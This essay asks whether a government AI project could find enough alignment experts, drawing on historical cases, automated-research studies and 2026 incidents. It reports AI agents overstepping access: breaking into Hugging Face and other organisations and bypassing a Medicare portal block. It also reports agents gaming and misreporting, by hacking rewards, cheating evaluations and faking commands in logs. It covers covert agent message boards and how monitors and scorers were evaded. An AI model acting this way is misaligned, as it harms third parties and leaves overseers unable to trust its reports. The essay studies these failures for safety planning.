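Pay would be the easiest problem for a large project to solve. Matching a $1 million package for 300 researchers would cost $300 million a year, which is 30 times CAISI's annual appropriation but little compared with the cost of frontier computing power. The project could also avoid the civil-service pay cap by employing researchers through a contractor. Los Alamos operated under a contract with the University of California, and contractors still run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. A separate rule caps government reimbursement for a contractor employee's pay at a little over $600,000 a year, but agencies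 can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

The Manhattan Project's starting point would be harder to reproduce. Nobody had built an atomic bomb in 1943, so the government could gather able physicists and let them learn together. A state AI program would start years behind companies whose staff have already done this learning. Scientists at Los Alamos could also test the bomb's components separately and then explode a trial device in the desert. An alignment team has no equally clear test, so talented newcomers could work for a long time without finding out what they had misunderstood.

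### Governments ahead of the universities

Cryptography shows that a government can also lead a field in peacetime. In 1970 James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ realized that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, but he couldn't find the mathematics to do it. Clifford Cocks, a number theorist, heard about the problem soon after joining GCHQ in 1973 and solved it in an evening. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three MIT researchers devised what was essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

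The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a longer lead in another area. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from IBM that the government adopted for general use. Outsiders suspected the agency of weakening the cipher's substitution tables. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then uses the differences between the results to work out the key.

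DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. They kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA, which also knew about it.

These agencies did excellent work while paying government salaries, but they had advantages that no government has in AI. Companies bought little cryptography in 1970, so the agencies had few competitors for staff. They also had decades of secret research and intercepted messages to learn from. Frontier labs are now closer to GCHQ's position in 1973 than government testing centers are, because the companies have the unpublished results and practical experience in AI.

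Still, the two cases are a reason not to judge a government's knowledge only by what it publishes. A small classified team could have ideas about alignment that nobody outside has seen, although it would struggle to hide the chips and electricity needed to train a frontier model.

Secrecy also slowed GCHQ down. The agency took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to a working method, whereas academics took about a year once Diffie and Hellman published. And expertise doesn't guarantee good advice. The NSA pushed for a shorter DES key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. By 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 could break it that way in a few days.

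### Taking over a lab

A government could take over the project that the labs' researchers already work on, rather than recruit them away. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily.

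Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, so the military wouldn't necessarily employ these researchers. He also expects officials to act late, as they did with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, Fermi waited months for a grant of just $6,000.

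Aschenbrenner argues for the project mainly on grounds of security and command, but his plan would also close most of the talent gap at once. The researchers would keep their colleagues and their code, and a contractor could keep paying them private-sector salaries. The government would gain people who remember how earlier models misbehaved, knowledge it wouldn't get from the weights alone.

The forecast still has time to come true, but the government has so far taken much smaller steps, such as setting up the Super Intelligence Force. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a LessWrong reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that governments usually buy military technology from private industry and that nuclear weapons are an exception. A stealth bomber depends on electricity and jet engines, but the government only needs to keep the last few steps of production secret. If AI is more like electricity,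 the government can keep buying it from private companies without the experts having to leave them.

One reader objected that someone who steals a model's weights has the hardest part of the product, which would give the government a reason to step in. This objection seems fair for the most capable models, but it is less convincing for ordinary military software built on them.

Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle safety competently. He prefers it because he expects competing companies to race, and because a single project could use some of its lead to solve safety problems.

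### Control of the company and control of its people

A government that takes over a company, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, gains power over the company's property and contracts, but the employees can still leave. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts don't force people to carry out ordinary employment contracts. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Congress could pass a law to draft specialists, but drafted researchers could work slowly or keep doubts about a model to themselves.

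In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. A government that had similar legal power and also controlled the country's computing power would be in a stronger position than that board, because no other American company could offer similar work. Researchers could still go abroad or to a university, and some are rich enough to retire.

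A government takeover of a lab might also remove one of its employees' main reasons to stay, because their unvested shares would probably lose much of their value. The state would probably have to buy out the shares or pay large retention bonuses.

Aschenbrenner expects researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". The vetting alone could remove many of them from the project. If the earlier estimate holds at the labs, between 100 and 150 of 300 researchers would be ineligible for a Top Secret clearance because they aren't US citizens. That is probably far more than would resign in protest, judging by how few people left Google and OpenAI over their Pentagon contracts. A president who wanted to keep the whole team would have to change the citizenship rule or leave much of the work unclassified.

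The people most worried about safety might be the first to resign, since many of them chose their jobs to make AI safer. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligent AI, left the company, which then dissolved their team. Leike said OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and he moved to Anthropic.

Anthropic's existence made that decision easier. Researchers at Los Alamos had no rival project to join, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist there known to have left for reasons of conscience. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, while nearly everyone else stayed and finished the work. A government monopoly might therefore lose fewer alignment researchers than OpenAI did, at least if the researchers believed a rival was close behind.

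Even moderate staff losses would reopen the gap over time. If a team of 60 alignment researchers lost a quarter of its members each year and couldn't replace them, it would have 34 left after two years. At 10% a year, it would have 49. Each replacement would face the same clearance rules as any other recruit, and new staff would have to learn from those who remained.

Giving worried researchers some power might persuade more of them to stay. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for the researcher to protect their anonymity. She also wants technical staff to have the power to trigger an emergency pause. She proposes these measures to reduce accidents, but they could also help with retention. Bacher had similar power in 1943, because the Army knew he would leave if it broke its promise.

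### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems could do most alignment research, a state would need far fewer human experts. Most of the encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents beat human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

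A larger study followed in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems to fix. Anthropic's research blog published the same work under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The ten problems were:

- deception
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
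- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how success is measured
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote it up. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored that model on three to five benchmarks.

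The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behavior a method covers:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

If a model was honest 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to full honesty (0.45 ÷ 0.60). The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on any one of them got an overall score of zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

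Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

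This comparison favors the agents because they could see how each attempt scored and try again, while the humans submitted ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison and note that researchers at frontier labs might have done better.

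Another test came closer to what a state program would need. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried to fix all ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. But the test covered only those ten problems, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

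The method is cheap enough for a government testing center. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the cost of the chips that train and test the models. Anthropic has also released the code. If more alignment work could be done this way, pay scales would matter much less.

### Research without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question, from researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 to run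 the AI model, and separate funds for experiments.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and each spent less than half of its model budget. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

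These are only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. However, a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Both main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the contrast is probably due largely to the tasks. The model did well when it got automatic feedback after every attempt on whether it had improved, and badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as a good answer. A state could now automate the repair of known, measurable failures, but it would still need people to find new failures and judge whether a model is safe enough to use.

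### Who checks the work?

An AI system that does safety research could mislead a government that relies on it, even if the system is honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from UK AISI, that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly. If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss.

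AI mistakes can also look unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same training may also share blind spots. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all five about once in 3,000 tries. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could pass all five 20% of the time, and a reviewer who saw only five good results might not notice that the tests shared an assumption.

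One of the rejected papers contained a similar mistake. The agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent that searched a model for hidden goals in six ways and then declared that the model had none would make the same mistake, with much worse consequences.

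The more successful study had some warning signs too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But another copy of Opus 4.8 did the checking, and the researchers warn that a model that pursued high scores more aggressively might hide its cheating better.

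A state would also depend on the labs for the AI agents that do the research. It can lose access to a model if the company withdraws it or if the government bars its use. As long as the Pentagon bars Claude from its work, for example, a Pentagon team couldn't repeat the Anthropic study with the same model. A classified project would need a copy of the agents' model that runs on its own secure network. Because the agents' methods work by retraining the model being fixed, the project would also need that model's weights or the lab's help with training it.

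A state could fall back on open-weight models, which trail closed models by only months in UK AISI's cyber tests, though they may be further behind in research. But the labs can use the same methods with more chips and unreleased models, so automation could make a government team much better and still leave it behind the labs.

Using agents for research would also change which people the government needed. Agents can already run experiments and improve known methods, which is much of what junior researchers do. The remaining work is choosing what to study and deciding which results to believe, and people who can do that are already the hardest to hire. UK AISI has some of them. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, had worked on the same question and noticed that its results seemed to come from choices the agent had made after the fact. If a government left all its research to agents,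 its staff would get less of this research experience, and it would have to hire its future reviewers from the labs.

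## Would missing expertise make a state project more dangerous?

A state that finds only some of the experts it needs may go ahead with its project anyway. Forethought says that running an AGI project more bureaucratically could cause it to fall behind competitors, or could lead to an AI takeover through incompetence. The takeover risk is less obvious, because a team that can't build powerful AI would seem to have none to lose control of.

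### Getting the model without its makers

A weak team can still lose control of a model that somebody else built. A government can buy access to a frontier model, compel a lab to hand one over, steal the weights, or download an openly released model. All four are much faster than building a skilled team, but they provide different amounts of safety knowledge. A seller usually supplies safeguards and support. A government that compels a lab can also get the training code, the logs and, for a while, the staff. One that steals the weights may get nothing else, and it can't consult the engineers. Open models come with documentation, but it rarely describes failed training attempts.

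The strongest argument that missing expertise is dangerous is the case where a state acquires a lab's existing model, because the state only has to be good at acquiring things. It gets the model's capability within weeks, but not the lab's tacit knowledge. The state may then connect the model to tax records, power grids or weapons. It may also train the model further for its own purposes and undo safety training that the new team didn't know about.

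A model's safety can depend heavily on more than its weights. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A state that held only the weights would have the more dangerous version. It could also buy or steal the instructions and software, which are easy to copy, but it would have more trouble acquiring the knowledge of why they work and which changes would break them.

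A state that imported an open-weight model wouldn't be far behind the labs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. UK AISI more recently put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. If that lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the cyber skills of OpenAI's July agents sometime between November 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

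Lagging a few months behind the labs can help a government, because the labs meet each new kind of failure first. If they publish candid accounts of what happened, the government can prepare, but only if someone there understands the warning well enough to act on it.

There seem to be few published safety tests of state-backed models. In September 2025 a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A researcher at the security firm Adversa AI jailbroke it within hours. The quick jailbreak looks like a result of importing capability and doing too little safety work. But UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, including those of frontier labs, so K2 Think may differ only in how quickly it was jailbroken.

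Jailbreak tests also measure resistance to misuse, which isn't the same as alignment. A model that refuses every request for a weapon recipe may still cheat on the tasks it is given. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and excellent jailbreak scores for a state's model would be little reassurance that its agents wouldn't do something similar.

### Following one project through five decisions

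OpenAI's account of the model behind the attack describes the training project in detail, from its goals to the decision to stop. OpenAI began training this model and several others in May and June 2026, and never meant to release this one. OpenAI has more alignment experts than most governments, so a government team with less expertise would probably have missed whatever OpenAI's staff missed.

A project first has to choose what training will reward. When OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package, the agent found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. Agents looked for such shortcuts more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model, and OpenAI thinks rewarding these attempts may have encouraged the model to try similar things in its cybersecurity tests. The agents learned to look for shortcuts when their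 intended tools were missing or broken, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A weaker team would see the score rise and might mistake it for progress. A checklist could require staff to read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, which would catch crude cheating but probably miss a trick nobody had anticipated. OpenAI itself measured the trend only afterwards, with a monitor it had improved using lessons from the investigation. An outside contractor could review the reward rules before training begins, but the model would keep finding shortcuts after the contractor left.

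The next decision is how to test the model. The evaluation here was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. The agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work alone, but they had turned an internal software store into a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there during the attack, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

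A checklist for testing AI agents would help a weak team a lot. It could require a known solution for every task, a way for the agent to stop, and proof that the test machines can't reach the internet. Contractors can also build good tests, but somebody has to check their work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company used tests from an outside partner, Irregular, and told its model Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and it broke into the systems of three real organizations.

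Staff then have to notice when a model behaves oddly. An OpenAI agent left the first message on the improvised board on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw such activity and forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service that hosted the board. The security team responded much as it would to an ordinary break-in. It blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The leaders of that response didn't realize there was a board or why it mattered, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

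A state could buy help with detecting misbehavior more easily than help with most other alignment work. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehavior, but didn't run it on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A government could require such a monitor on every run. However, OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and the monitor works only while models write down what they are really doing.

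Someone still has to interpret an alert. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two specialists from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, later listed five things she had been very wrong about when she started.

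Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few separate escapes by agents trying to steal the answers to their tasks. Instead, about 1,200 agents were cooperating, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a trick for working out any answer, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't do. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it.

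The right remedy depends on the agents' motive, and a team that thought they wanted answers might lock the answers away and restart the evaluation while the agents kept trying to deceive the scorer. On their second-to-last day, the investigators also discovered that agents had been trying to manipulate their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another, and a team that didn't suspect this would have trusted its logs.

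No checklist could replace this kind of judgment, but outside specialists supplied some of it at OpenAI. A state could also hire such specialists if they could get clearances and enough access. METR acknowledges that a full search for the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few people can do this work, and a government without its own experts would have trouble telling whether it had hired the right ones.

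Someone also has to decide when to stop an evaluation. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A government could copy this rule, which would protect even a weak team because people who couldn't explain an alarm would have to stop. But they would have to stop often, and each time someone would need to know when it was safe to restart. A contractor can advise the project's leaders on when to restart, but the leaders have to decide.

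### How well did the experts do?

Expertise is not enough to make a project safe. The leading labs had several serious incidents in 2026, and a government testing institute had one too.

| Incident in 2026 | Who found it | How late | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI's alert came on 19 July | Hugging Face caught the intrusion; OpenAI got a security alert about unusual use of credentials |
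| Claude breaks into three organizations, from April | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | A review of 141,006 evaluation runs |
| Agents act without permission in a UK AISI test, from 25 July | UK AISI | Up to three days | General security monitoring |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, in June | OpenAI | It told Australia on 10 September | OpenAI's internal review |

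Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July. Hugging Face found that commercial AI models were little help in its investigation because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Imported capability helped the defenders instead, as Hugging Face ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to rebuild a timeline of around 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

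Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It started on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Searching so many transcripts and working out what the models had believed took skill, but checking the internet connection beforehand would have been much simpler.

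Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had reason to think its targets were part of an exercise. That explanation is only partly convincing, because one of the models, Opus 4.7, recognized in four runs that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack each time. A newer test model stopped when it realized its target was real, which is encouraging, but this was not a controlled comparison.

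UK AISI's case is the closest to a state project, because the government was running the agents itself. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

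The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute shut down every run within about an hour. It responded much better than OpenAI had in May and June. But the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the labs' filters against misuse, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI concedes that it didn't reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began four days after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so even a skilled government team can be slow to act on another developer's warning.

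In the Australian case, the government didn't know that an AI agent had entered one of its systems. OpenAI was training models to answer questions about health data and public spending. When the Medicare portal blocked an agent's request, the agent got around the restriction and opened files that weren't public, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal held aggregated statistics, and officials don't believe the agent reached any personal medical information.

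The Australian government says OpenAI became aware of the activity in August. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks after the breach, by emailing a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). OpenAI later admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

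The case is poor evidence about how a state AI project would perform, because the people who run a statistics portal aren't alignment researchers and Anthropic's private victims were just as unaware. It does show how much a government can depend on a lab to tell it about the lab's own mistakes, and to do so promptly.

These incidents show that hiring experts doesn't make a project safe, but having less expertise could still make one more dangerous. The people who discovered the incidents were mostly doing security work. Alignment expertise mattered more afterwards, when investigators had to explain what the agents were trying to do. A project with less expertise might have fixed the security hole without investigating further, or never have looked for a problem at all. If a state project reports no incidents, it may be safer than the labs or just worse at finding its failures.

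Preventing several of the failures would have taken more care, but not much rare knowledge. A moderately skilled government team that checked every connection and monitored every run could have avoided Anthropic's breaches, and might have stopped OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face. The team would still be at risk if its model learned to hide its behavior from the monitor.

### Leaders who can't judge a warning

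A well-staffed project can also fail because its leaders don't recognize a serious warning. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching because the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated found that the most senior launch officials had not heard about the engineers' advice.

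Many of the managers involved were engineers themselves. A political appointee in charge of an AI project would know less, and the warnings might be vaguer. The Thiokol engineers could point to a physical part and a temperature, while an alignment researcher might have only some odd transcripts and a suspicion that the model can detect when someone is testing it.

Suppose researchers on a project raise 20 alarms in a year, two of which concern a real danger. A leader who dismisses all 20 will be right 90% of the time and may get credit for keeping the project on schedule. A leader with technical knowledge could ask whether the alarming behavior appeared in a second model, or whether the model could have had access to the scoring rules for the test. Without that knowledge, a leader has to go by the researchers' rank, confidence or loyalty. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an organization's incentives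 to favor the people with the least cautious assessments unless there are strong safeguards.

The Army officer at Oak Ridge showed that a leader doesn't have to be an expert to act on good advice. But Feynman could tell him that Los Alamos would refuse responsibility for the plant if he didn't follow it. An alignment researcher who can only write a memo is easier to ignore.

### Which safeguards need the scarce experts?

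Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 proposals for a centralized US project would give such warnings more force. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to block the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its next use. They would do this before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model internally, and before it received wider access. Each approval would require a supermajority of the board.

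The board's members would be among the hardest people to find, because they would have to be independent of the labs and able to judge whether a safety case was sound. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for them at CAISI, METR and Redwood Research, among other places, since the project may already have drafted many of the labs' own staff. But all three outside investigators at OpenAI came from METR and Redwood, so recruiting such people to the board would leave fewer to investigate the next incident.

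Other parts of the plan would draw on the same small group. Her dissent channel follows a Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, the panel members understand the issue and come from outside the employee's chain of command. She also wants an internal audit team to look for weaknesses in the project's alignment methods, but acknowledges that few people have experience in both AI and auditing. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each major step, although no established method exists.

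Her pause rules depend less on rare experts. Any technical employee could halt a training run through a designated contact. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can trigger a stop. A project can set up such a system without any alignment researchers, but it works only if someone on the staff recognizes the danger. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June.

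The project could also copy existing systems for urgent messages. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC to alert top officials to national security threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For an AI project, the difficult part would be deciding which test results should trigger a message. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that tests for the most dangerous capabilities still need a lot of research, and recommends very cautious reporting thresholds in the meantime. Such thresholds can make up for some of the project's missing expertise.

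Two more of her proposals need different skills. A geopolitics division would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises, which is familiar work for intelligence analysts. A verification project would develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. It would need hardware engineers and could operate outside the core project with looser security requirements.

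A state short of alignment experts would struggle to staff the full plan. If the board had five members, the audit team ten and the risk team eight, the project would need 23 specialists to check other people's work, while the whole US testing center has perhaps 30 staff. Managers would be tempted to give one person two jobs, and researchers might then judge their own team's safety case. A small project would probably do better reserving its few experts for judging safety cases and interpreting strange behavior, and using simple rules for monitoring and emergency stops.

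Under the most important of those rules, a team can't move to the next stage without a convincing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before watertight safety cases for them are possible, so she expects pauses to be necessary. A project without enough experts would find such cases even harder to write, so if it followed the rule honestly, it would spend much of its time paused.

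## Would lower competence make a state project slower, and therefore safer?

A project that keeps pausing, or can't get its training runs to work, may never build an AI system it could lose control of. People who would welcome an incompetent state project are counting on this. Whether they are right depends on how much each extra expert speeds up the project compared with how much safer that expert makes it, and on what the labs and rival countries do in the meantime.

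### Speed and skill in one calculation

Let q be the chance that the project reaches dangerous capability before adequate safety methods exist, and let m be the chance that it then loses control of what it has built. The risk of disaster is

R = q × m

Good engineers tend to raise q by getting the project to dangerous capability sooner, while good alignment researchers tend to lower m. The projects and numbers in this table are invented.

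| Invented project | q | m | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Weak, builds its own model | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Weak, imports a model's weights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The weak project that builds its own model has the lowest risk, although it would lose control of a dangerous model four times out of five. The middling project is five times as risky, because it is ten times as likely to reach dangerous capability early but half as likely to lose control. Going from middling to expert lowers the risk, because q rises by 60% while m falls by 75%. More expertise lowers R only if m falls by a larger factor than q rises. A government that starts to improve a very weak project could therefore make it much more dangerous before making it safer.

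Importing weights makes the weak project 14 times as risky, because it no longer has to build the model itself.

The low risk of the homemade project also depends on other people. Its slowness helps only if they make AI safer in the meantime, as with the slow team in the earlier example of repeated training runs. Otherwise q rises with every year the project continues.

R also leaves out the risk that a project reaches dangerous capability after adequate methods exist but applies them wrongly. Suppose the weak project has a 60% chance of getting there that late, and a 10% chance of then misapplying the methods. That adds 0.06 to its risk, for a total of 0.10. This is higher than the expert project's risk, which stays at 0.08 if the experts apply the methods correctly.

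### Builders and alignment staff

Suppose the middling project can hire ten more people. Ten engineers might raise q from 0.5 to 0.7 and leave m at 0.4, which increases the risk from 0.20 to 0.28. Ten alignment researchers might instead leave q at 0.5 and cut m to 0.2, which halves the risk to 0.10, though the two teams would look equally competent in a staff count.

Pay ceilings probably keep out more builders than alignment researchers. A civilian project might therefore be short mainly of builders, which is less dangerous than being short of alignment researchers, but a military project might not have the same shortage.

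The distinction is less clear in practice, because leaders can offset a safety gain by taking more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that choose when to deploy a risky technology. They find that when competitors are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer helps less than expected and can even backfire, because states then take more risks. If alignment staff halve m from 0.4 to 0.2, and leaders respond by moving so much faster that q doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, R stays at 0.12.

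### Slower than what?

A slow state project delays dangerous AI only if it replaces something faster. Suppose the private labs together have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the state project's risk is independent of theirs, and the labs don't change their behavior. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows the chance of at least one disaster if the state project runs alongside the labs and if it replaces them.

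| Invented state project | Joins the labs | Replaces the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 17.2% | 8% |
| Middling | 28% | 20% |
| Weak, builds its own model | 13.6% | 4% |
| Weak, imports a model's weights | 60.4% | 56% |

Every state project that runs alongside the labs adds to the risk, including the very slow one, which doesn't slow anyone else down. Replacing the labs with the weak homemade project cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, but replacing them with a middling project raises it from 10% to 20%.

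A "public AI" project like those some people propose for the United States would operate alongside the labs, while a government that used the Defense Production Act to take most of the country's computing power would replace them. A government takeover of a lab is harder to place in the table, because the state would start with the lab's newest model and may slow down only later, as staff leave.

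A single American project might also be faster than the labs. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Forethought points out that such a project could pool the computing power that companies now divide among themselves, but finds it unclear whether this would outweigh the bureaucracy and reduced innovation.

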